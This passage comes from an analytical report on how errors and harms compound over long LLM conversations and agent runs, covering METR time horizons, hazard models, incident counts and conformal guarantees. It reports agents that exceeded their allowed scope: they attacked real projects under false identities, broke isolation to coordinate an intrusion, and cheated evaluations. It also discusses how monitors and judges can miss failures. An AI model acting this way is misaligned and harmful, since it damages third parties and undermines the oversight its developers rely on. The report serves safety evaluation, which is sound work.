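Even with the final summary, which repeats the whole instruction, GPT-4o was 16 points below its single-turn score. The earlier turns evidently still hurt its performance after it had received all the missing information.

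These results don't follow LeCun's formula either. In a smaller experiment, Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces and found that two were enough to cause the problem. Splitting them further made little difference to reliability. If the second turn had reduced success from 90 to 65 per cent, and every later turn had reduced it by the same factor, only about 9 per cent of eight-turn conversations would have succeeded (author's own arithmetic). The loss seems to come from spreading the instruction over more than one turn, rather than from a fixed risk at each turn.

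The simulated conversations were artificial. Users revealed details one at a time and never wandered off the subject, and each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer. Laban and Hayashi believe real conversations would show a larger drop. But real users often give most of their requirements at the start. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be a different size in current ones.

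Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute this explanation and attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. They report that a method aimed at this gap significantly reduced the drop across a range of models. If they are right, the drop isn't an unavoidable effect of length. Even then, a model's underlying ability won't keep users from getting wrong answers unless the product includes such a method.

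### Safeguards in long conversations

Both experiments measured whether answers were correct, so their results don't show how often models produce harmful content. The evidence on harm in long conversations includes statements by OpenAI. In August 2025, after a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT, the company acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, after many messages, might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

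In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced safety updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that develops over a conversation, including through subtle or changing cues. Safeguards can weaken as the context grows, but these updates address a somewhat different problem, which is that a safeguard can miss a danger that no single message reveals. In that case, a longer conversation contains useful evidence, and a model that ignored earlier turns, as the reasoning models did in the addition task, would be less safe.

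The 2025 statement acknowledges a weakness but does not give its rate, which greatly affects the risk in a long conversation. Suppose a model breaks a safeguard in one reply out of 10,000. If this rate stays constant, the chance of at least one violation in a conversation of 200 replies is about 2 per cent. If the rate instead rises steadily to 1 per cent by the last reply, the chance is about 64 per cent (author's own arithmetic). A test of only the first reply cannot distinguish these cases, so evaluators have to run long conversations.

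## How do errors add up over an agent's actions?

An agent's output goes to a tool that acts on it, often before anyone has read it. To get the chance that a run has no ruinous step, we still multiply probabilities across steps, but each step is now an action, and its risk depends on more than the model.

An agent may write several hundred tokens of reasoning and code before it sends a command. Until then, it can correct a wrong line before it does any harm. Once the tool runs the command, one wrong token in a file path can cause it to delete the wrong folder. The rate of wrong actions therefore doesn't follow from the rate of wrong tokens. If each token of a 300-token command had a one in 100,000 chance of ruining it, and the agent corrected nothing, about 0.3 per cent of commands would go wrong, and about 45 per cent of 200-command runs would include at least one wrong command (author's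 own arithmetic).

The environment then responds, sometimes with an error message containing information that the agent couldn't have got from its own text. Recoverable errors can therefore be easier to notice than in an essay. But the response may also be a web page written by a stranger, or a state unlike anything in the training data. The environment also determines which actions the agent can undo. The agent may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't unsend an email that the recipient has read.

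Let $h_t$ now be the hazard rate at action $t$ rather than at token $t$. A run of $H$ actions survives with probability

$$S(H) = \prod_{t=1}^{H}(1-h_t) \approx \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{H} h_t\Big),$$

where the approximation holds if every $h_t$ is small. Only the sum of the hazards matters, so an agent that reads 990 files and overwrites ten may have nearly all of its risk in the ten. If the hazard rate is the same at every action, survival falls exponentially and the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom.

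### Ord's half-life

The best data on how agents' success depends on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the agent on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's success against the logarithm of the human time. A two-hour time horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

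Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. One possible explanation is that tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed. With a constant failure rate, an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

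If $T_{50}$ is the 50 per cent horizon, success on a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/T_{50}}$. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} = 0.322 .$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. The exponential model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. An exponential curve also fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one free parameter instead of two.

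Humans didn't fit the constant-hazard pattern. Their success rate was about 50 per cent on tasks of 1.5 hours and still above 20 per cent at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4 per cent (this report's calculation; the paper prints 6.25 per cent, the value for 6 hours). Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the human data mix people of different ability.

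Ord took the agents' exponential curve as a sign that they recover poorly from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Both could be true, since agents can get better at recovering from mistakes and still do it poorly.

### The curve falls too early and too slowly

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. What changed his mind were fits of the Weibull curve,

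$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

to METR's data. In this curve $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the direction of the hazard, which is constant if $k = 1$, falls over time if $k < 1$ and rises if $k > 1$. The fitted $k$ was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Compared with an exponential curve with the same 50 per cent horizon, these agents fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones.

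METR's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, show the same pattern. Its 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours. A constant hazard would imply an 80 per cent horizon of at least 5 hours, but METR's estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon is at most 0.19, which corresponds to a $k$ of about 0.69 or less (author's own arithmetic).

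A curve over many different tasks can have this shape even if the hazard within every task is constant, a possibility Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote. The shape therefore doesn't show that an agent becomes safer the longer it has worked without failing.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy. Its half-life is 4.4 human hours on hard tasks and 130 human hours on easy ones, and the hazard stays constant during each task. The table compares the resulting success rates with those of an agent whose half-life is 16 hours on every task (author's own arithmetic).

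| Length of task (human hours) | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | Single half-life of 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| 3.1 | 61% | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| 16 | 8% | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 | 0.05% | 77% | 39% | 12.5% |

The mixed agent has both of the horizons estimated for Mythos Preview. Its average hazard seems to fall from about 8 per cent per hour at the start to under 2 per cent at 16 hours, but only because the agent has failed most of the hard tasks by then, and failed tasks no longer count towards the average.

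Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this explanation is always available for curves like METR's. Written as a function of time, METR's logistic curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

Whenever $\beta$ is at most 1, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces the curve exactly. $\beta$ is at most 1 if the 80 per cent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview. Zhao also proves that the same curve can come from tasks whose hazard rises as they go on. More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve this ambiguity, because it would remain even if we knew the curve perfectly.

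### What repeated runs add

METR runs each task several times, which gives information that the curve leaves out. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range around its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, six runs of a task would all have the same result only 3 per cent of the time (author's own arithmetic).

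Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate the direction of the hazard. Suppose that task $i$ has its own constant hazard $\lambda_i$, so that one run succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. Two independent runs both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda_i t}$, which is the chance of a single success on a task twice as long. This stays true after averaging over tasks, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the hazard follows a Weibull curve instead, then

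$$P(\text{two successes at length } t) = S\big(2^{1/k}\, t\big).$$

Requiring a second success is equivalent to making the task more than twice as long if the hazard falls as the task goes on, and less than twice as long if it rises.

If the hazard is constant, the 50 per cent horizon for succeeding in all four of four runs should be a quarter of the single-run horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. In this model, that ratio implies a $k$ of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises within tasks, whereas the single-run curves had suggested a $k$ of 0.6.

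Zhao's own estimates are more mixed. No model's 95 per cent interval was consistent only with a falling hazard. When Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, the intervals were consistent only with a rising hazard for all five frontier models in METR's older dataset and for three of the five in the newer one. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, this was true of none of the ten frontier models.

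A $k$ above 1 may also have a less dramatic explanation. Human time may measure difficulty badly, so a task that takes a person twice as long is often more than twice as hard for an agent. Runs of a task may also agree because they share a fault in the test equipment, which would push the estimate towards a rising hazard. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to cut the same task to several lengths and run each version repeatedly. Sinha and colleagues did something similar in their addition experiment, which used a very simple task, and found that accuracy per turn fell as runs went on in models without written reasoning.

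I think this leaves open whether the hazard rises or falls during a real task. A falling pooled curve is poor evidence that an agent can be left unattended after a good first hour, since that hour may have gone well only because the task was easy.

### High reliability and very long tasks

The choice of curve matters most at the high success rates that many uses require. The next table gives the 99 per cent horizon under three curves, each with a 50 per cent horizon of exactly 16 hours. The second and third also have the reported 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours (author's own arithmetic).

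| Curve | 99 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 4 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 2 minutes |

The disagreement is larger in the fits that Ord discusses, where the Weibull curve gives a 99 per cent horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. The two curves fit the data about equally well, so Ord calls these horizons deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

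What an 80 per cent horizon means also depends on whether it refers to a typical task of a given length or to the average over all such tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences in difficulty changed the 80 per cent horizon by about a factor of ten.

METR warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that this estimate is so uncertain because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take humans, and because the best models complete nearly all of the suite.

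This weakens the test on Mythos Preview considerably. If its true 50 per cent horizon were 9.6 hours, a constant hazard would give exactly the reported 80 per cent horizon (author's own arithmetic). Both horizons also come from one fitted curve, so they aren't independent checks.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

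OpenAI's internal results show a similarly slow decline with task length. *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 46 per cent of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and on 35 per cent of those needing four to eight. If the hazard were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, to about 21 per cent (author's own arithmetic). Differences in difficulty could again explain the slower decline. The same agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

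### Failing a task and doing harm

All of these figures measure only whether an agent produced the required result. An agent can fail harmlessly by giving up, or succeed but delete somebody's files along the way. Two agents that each complete 80 of 100 tasks can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

Harm needs its own hazard rate. It also accumulates differently, because a harmful action doesn't have to end the run. One run can contain several, so the average number of harmful actions per run can be higher than the share of runs with at least one.

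A more capable agent can cause harm in a larger share of its runs, even if its success rate improves, because it can take on longer tasks. Suppose an agent does harm in one action out of 10,000. On tasks of 50 actions, about 0.5 per cent of runs contain a harmful action. If a better model can take on tasks of 1,000 actions at the same rate of harm per action, the figure rises to 9.5 per cent (author's own arithmetic).

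Success can be hard to define when an agent uses forbidden means. METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. A single success rate can't describe such a model, because the rate depends on which successes the evaluator counts.

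### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published counts of harmful conduct that we can compare with a statistical model that treats actions as independent. In July 2026, it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, across ten of the runs, that were directed at real people and organizations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

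The average was 19/122, or 0.16 actions per run. If the actions had occurred independently at that rate, about

$$122 \times \big(1 - e^{-19/122}\big) \approx 18$$

runs would have contained at least one. Only ten did, so the actions were clustered. Part of the clustering comes from pooling models with very different rates, as the table shows (expected numbers are the author's own arithmetic).

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs affected | Runs expected if actions were independent |
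|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each model its own rate lowers the expected total from 18 to 16, which is still well above ten. If 17 actions are scattered at random over the 43 runs of Mythos 5, the chance that they fall into nine runs or fewer is about one in 3,000 (author's own arithmetic). This figure is only a rough guide, because someone had to decide where one action ended and the next began.

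AISI's account suggests two reasons for the clustering. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so one step led to the next. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the agent believe no solution existed within the permitted scope, which may have raised the hazard for the whole run. The counts alone can't separate these causes, for the same reason that METR's curves can't separate a changing hazard from varied tasks. AISI notes that some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake doesn't explain every case.

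The runs weren't independent of each other either, because an action in one run changed the hazard in another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and it also left accounts and files that later agents found and used.

According to AISI, the agents acted as they did to complete the task. Because the harm was a means to success rather than a result of failure, training an agent to persist until it succeeds could raise its rates of both success and harm.

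We can't use 10 in 122 as the rate for ordinary products, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI also says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

### Many agents failing together

Correlation matters even more when many copies of a model work at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of joining in a harmful activity. On average, 1.2 agents join, whether or not their choices are correlated. If the choices are independent, at least one agent joins in 70 per cent of such deployments, but ten or more join in fewer than one in a million. If the agents all follow the same cue, none join in 999 out of 1,000 deployments, and all 1,200 join in the remaining one (author's own arithmetic).

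The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was much closer to the second case. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In its November report, OpenAI writes that its researchers' work on safety and alignment grew faster after the company responded to the incident.

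1,200 agents that share a model, a task and a message board provide much less evidence about risk than 1,200 independent observations would. Their behavior is correlated, like the words in the corpus whose documents each repeat one word a thousand times. A successful earlier test with the same set-up would have counted as roughly one safe deployment, not 1,200 safe runs.

Correlated errors also weaken a common precaution, which is to have a second agent check the first. If each agent misses a certain danger 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. If they are copies of one model and miss it for the same reason, both may miss it once in 100 (author's own arithmetic).

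### Judging a sequence of actions

In the most serious case AISI describes, many of the steps would look ordinary on their own. People look up a project's maintainers, open accounts, propose code changes and comment on proposals every day, so a reviewer who sees only one of these actions has little reason to stop it. The actions become suspicious when the same agent does all of them for one purpose. OpenAI's safety updates of May 2026 addressed a similar problem in conversations, where the danger may not show in any single message.

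Suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful, and that each of ten actions is twice as likely in a harmful run as in an ordinary one. After one such action, the chance that the run is harmful is 0.02 per cent. After all ten, it is about 9 per cent if the actions are independent evidence (author's own arithmetic). Related actions provide overlapping evidence, so the real increase would be smaller.

The judgement also has to come early enough to prevent unsanctioned actions. AISI discovered its incident when general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, after agents had been acting outside their scope for up to three days. It's now introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen during an evaluation. Stopping each of the ten affected runs right after its first unsanctioned action would have prevented at least nine of the 19 (author's own arithmetic), but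 not the first in each run. If an action is irreversible, the check has to come before the tool runs the command.

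## What does it take to guarantee a whole output or a whole run?

One way to guarantee a whole run is to bound the risk of each step, provided the bounds hold in the situations the model reaches. Another is to treat each run as one observation and collect many runs.

### Adding up the risk of each step

For a history $x_{<t}$, meaning everything in a run before step $t$, let $r(x_{<t})$ be the probability that the model's next step is catastrophic. For a run of $H$ steps,

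$$P(\text{at least one catastrophic step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{rollouts}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(x_{<t})\right].$$

The proof uses two facts. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, and the probability that step $t$ is catastrophic is the average of $r$ over the histories that the model reaches at that step. Neither fact requires the steps to be independent.

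*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves this rule for any chain of decisions. It also uses the survival product to derive a slightly tighter version for limits on the hazard rate.

If an agent performs 500 actions per episode, each with a hazard rate of at most one in a million, the probability that an episode contains a catastrophic step is at most 0.0005. A million episodes can therefore include up to 500 failed ones on average. If the hazard rate is exactly one in a million at every action, the expected number is 499.9, so simply adding the hazard rates overestimates it only slightly. To get the expected number below one, we would need a hazard rate below two in a billion (author's own arithmetic).

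In general, keeping the risk of a run below $\varepsilon$ requires an average hazard rate of at most $\varepsilon/H$. The strongest limit holds for every history the model can reach. For example, an agent whose tools can't delete files has a hazard rate of zero for deletion, even after a history that an attacker wrote. A limit on the average over the model's own rollouts is also enough to keep the risk of a run below $\varepsilon$.

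A limit on the average hazard rate over training contexts isn't enough to guarantee a whole run. Suppose an agent always does damage after a certain error message, which precedes one in ten million of the actions in its training data. The average hazard rate over those contexts is $10^{-7}$, which would imply a risk of 0.005 per cent over a run of 500 actions. But if the agent triggers the message in one run out of 20, the risk is 5 per cent. The agent's rollouts contain the message 1,000 times as often as the training data do, and the risk is higher by the same factor (author's own arithmetic). Nobody knows how large this factor can get for a real agent. The KL event bound doesn't depend on it, but it requires an excess loss too small to measure.

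### Why calibrated steps are not enough

Developers could try to estimate the risk of each step by asking the agent how confident it is. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the steps with a stated confidence of 90 per cent succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying calibrated confidences can still give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds.

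In their example, a single fair coin decides both steps of a two-step run. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. A confidence of 1/2 is calibrated for every step in both cases, but the product is 1/4, which is wrong in both. The correct calculation multiplies 1/2 by the chance that the second step succeeds given that the first one has, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The sum rule remains valid because it only caps the chance of failure at 1/2 + 1/2, or 100 per cent.

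Li proves that in runs of three or more steps, complete information about every pair of steps doesn't determine the risk of the whole run. Lin and colleagues use the correlation between each step and the success of all the steps before it to derive an upper bound on the error from multiplying the steps' success probabilities. But in a representative 20-step case, the bound exceeds 1 once these correlations reach about 0.13, which makes it uninformative.

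The confidence estimates are also weak. Lin and colleagues tested four models in runs of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all points in the runs hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Testing whole runs

If we count a whole run as one observation, its steps can depend on each other in any way. Suppose a model fails in a share $q$ of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-q)^n$. A 95 per cent upper limit rules out every $q$ for which a clean record would have a probability below 5 per cent, so we solve

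$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 300 runs, the limit is 1 per cent, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. A single failure in three million runs raises the limit to about 1.6 in a million. A model with a true failure rate of one in ten million would still fail at least once in three million runs 26 per cent of the time, and so miss the one-in-a-million target (author's own arithmetic).

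Counting actions instead of runs doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Three million runs of 500 actions contain 1.5 billion actions. If none failed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of two failures per billion actions, and multiplying by 500 gives the same limit of one in a million per run (author's own arithmetic). Counting actions also requires assuming that actions in the same run are independent.

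The rule assumes a fixed model. If a developer tests ten versions for three million runs each, and each has a true failure rate of one in a million, the chance that at least one finishes without a failure is about 40 per cent (author's calculation). So a developer who changes the model after each failure and tests again may eventually pass by luck. Strictly, an update to the model or its tools also requires a new test.

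The runs must also come from the same distribution as runs in deployment. This fails if users bring new kinds of task, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Runs by agents that share a message board, as in the Hugging Face incident, aren't independent.

Finally, a judge has to recognize the failures. If the judge misses half of them at random, the limit doubles to $6/n$. If the judge never notices a certain kind of failure, a clean record places no limit on how often that kind occurs. Reading three million transcripts would take people far too long, so in practice the judge would usually be another model, which may share the agent's blind spots.

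### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a score that may be unreliable into a guarantee by checking it against past examples. Suppose we have 99 past examples and a new one, all exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. We score each one by how badly the model did. Ignoring ties, the new example has a 1/100 chance of having the worst score, so the worst past score is a limit that the new score will stay within 99 per cent of the time. We don't need to assume anything about how the model works.

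For a classifier, conformal prediction produces a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Nobody can list all possible texts, so Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set by sampling. Their method draws an answer from the model and discards it if its estimated quality is too low or it closely resembles an earlier answer. Sampling stops when a confidence score for the set is high enough or the number of samples reaches a maximum (20 in the experiments).

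Three thresholds control this process. To choose them, Quach and colleagues use a calibration set of prompts and an admission function, which decides whether an answer is acceptable. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration data, the chosen thresholds satisfy

$$P(\text{the set contains at least one acceptable answer}) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

for a new prompt from the same source. If no thresholds pass the statistical test, the method abstains.

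The test is closely related to the rule of three. For given thresholds, it calculates the probability of seeing at most the observed number of failures if the true failure rate were $\epsilon$. With no failures on $n$ prompts, this probability is $(1-\epsilon)^n$, so at $\delta = 0.05$ the smallest $\epsilon$ that can pass is again about $3/n$, even before the correction for trying many thresholds (author's own arithmetic).

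The guarantee doesn't identify which answer is acceptable. A radiologist could compare several draft reports and choose one, but an agent can't carry out every plan in a set when only one may be safe. Sampling also takes more attempts when the model rarely succeeds. If each sample had an independent 30 per cent chance of being acceptable, it would take nine samples to have at least a 95 per cent chance of getting an acceptable one (author's own arithmetic).

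Quach and colleagues also give a method that selects sentences from answers so that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every selected sentence is correct. This guarantee is closer to what we want from a long text, since one false sentence counts as a failure. But the method can meet it by selecting very few sentences, and those may omit information the reader needs.

Both guarantees depend heavily on the admission function. For news summaries, Quach and colleagues accepted a generated summary if its wording overlapped enough with a human-written one. A summary could pass this test and still get an important fact wrong. For X-ray reports, they accepted a generated report if another model gave it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report.

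### Conformal methods for agents

The steps of an agent's run aren't exchangeable, because each one depends on what happened before. Researchers have dealt with this either by adding up separate guarantees for a small number of steps or by calibrating on complete runs.

Li studied a security agent that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the kind of attack, outputting a set of labels at each stage. To keep the chance that any set misses its true label below $\alpha$, Li limits the chance of a miss at each of the $K$ stages to $\alpha/K$ and applies the sum rule. Across six language models and two datasets, both sets contained the true label 92.7 per cent of the time on average, against a target of 90 per cent.

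This works for two stages, but the sets grow as the limit for each stage shrinks. If a total limit of 10 per cent is split evenly over 500 steps, each step gets 0.02 per cent. Each step then needs at least 4,999 calibration examples, because with fewer the method has to include every possible label (author's own arithmetic).

*PASC* (2026) takes the worst score across all stages of an example and calibrates that one number instead of dividing the limit. In a three-stage language pipeline, this raised the share of examples with every stage correct by 3 percentage points compared with dividing the limit, with sets of the same size. The method needs scores from every stage on the same examples, and Li points out that these may not be available when the stages come from different vendors.

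Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on complete agent runs. Each step $j$ gets a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, based for instance on how well a retrieved document supports the answer. The score for the run is

$$S = 1 - \prod_{j}(1 - S_j),$$

and the system accepts the run if $S$ is at most a threshold $\lambda$. Otherwise it abstains, tries again or calls a person. To choose $\lambda$, Opoku and Banahene take $n$ past runs with audited outcomes and count the failed runs that each threshold would have accepted. They pick the largest $\lambda$ for which

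$$\frac{1 + \text{number of accepted failures}}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The extra 1 covers the possibility that the next run fails. If past and future runs are exchangeable, the probability that the system accepts the next run and it fails is at most $\alpha$, up to a small error from searching a grid of thresholds. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way. The scores don't have to be accurate either, because poor scores only make the system reject more good runs.

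This guarantee limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, not of accepted runs. If $\alpha$ is 5 per cent and the system accepts 10 per cent of runs, half of the accepted runs could fail. For an $\alpha$ of one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 audited runs, even if none of them failed (author's own arithmetic). That is about a third of the number the rule of three requires, because this guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets rather than with 95 per cent confidence.

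This method also counts an intervention as zero loss. That makes sense for a system that looks things up and then answers, since nobody has acted on the answer yet. But if an agent deletes a database at step 10 and the system intervenes at step 11, the run still counts as safe. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run early, but the loss would still have to include damage done before the stop.

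*CORA* (2026) checks each action before it is executed, which is necessary when actions are irreversible. It applies the same kind of calibration to agents that operate a phone's interface, and executes an action only if the action's risk score is below a threshold. This guarantees that the expected rate of harmful executed actions is at most $\alpha$. *CORA* suggests an $\alpha$ of 0.01 as an example. By the sum rule, a task of 50 actions could then include 0.5 harmful actions on average (this report's arithmetic). A limit of 1 per cent for the whole task would require an $\alpha$ of 0.0002.

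### When the inputs change

Conformal guarantees can fail completely when the data change. Li took classifiers calibrated on one dataset of network traffic and used them on another. In all 12 tests, the prediction sets never contained the true label, even where the classifier's first guess was right 78 per cent of the time. The classifier still ranked the labels fairly well, but its scores for the new data no longer met the old threshold. Almost all the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing the true labels, but a change that left the sets looking normal would be harder to notice.

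Opoku and Banahene deal with gradual change by giving more weight to past runs that resemble current ones. This reduces the effective number of runs, and the guarantee depends on the assumption that risk changes smoothly as the runs change. An attacker will look for cases where this assumption fails, such as a web page that resembles thousands of harmless ones except for one hidden instruction.

Deploying a safeguard can change the data, because people and other agents respond to it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), which predicts the movements of interacting agents, treats trajectories as exchangeable only within one iteration and collects a new calibration set for each iteration. A chatbot's developer could also collect a new set after every change to the chatbot's safeguards, but each set would need as many labelled runs as the first.

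Other methods update their evidence continuously. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) is for models that can answer or abstain. For each possible confidence threshold, it keeps a running product that grows when the model answers correctly and shrinks when it answers wrongly. If the threshold is unsafe throughout the period, the probability that the product ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$, again by Ville's inequality. The operator can therefore check the evidence after every answer without invalidating the test. The method requires feedback on whether past answers were right. A threshold that was safe last month may also be unsafe for next month's questions.

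*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses a similar product to detect when a deployed model's risk has risen above a limit. If the risk stays below the limit, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. This guarantee doesn't limit how many failures occur before a justified alarm, so the monitoring is useful when many small failures precede a serious one, but not when the first failure is catastrophic.

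None of these methods gives a useful limit against an attacker who can choose any input, because a model can do well on average over prompts and still always fail on a rare type of prompt.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows a given behaviour. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities, even if it's one in a billion, too rare to appear in an ordinary test.

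If a deployment receives prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance of at least one harmful response is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Most of this risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a deployment larger than the test will include prompts with even higher ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how high these will be. Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that only one prompt in $n$ has a higher elicitation probability. Under an assumption from extreme value theory about the tail of the distribution, $-\log Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$. They fit this law to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate to larger $n$.

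Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\log Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so it shrinks by a third each time $n$ grows tenfold. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst prompt in 100,000 is about one in 60 (author's own arithmetic). A developer who saw no harmful response in 1,000 test prompts would learn from this forecast that a larger deployment will probably produce one.

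Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent of all forecasts were too low. They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the questions were synthetic and multiple-choice.

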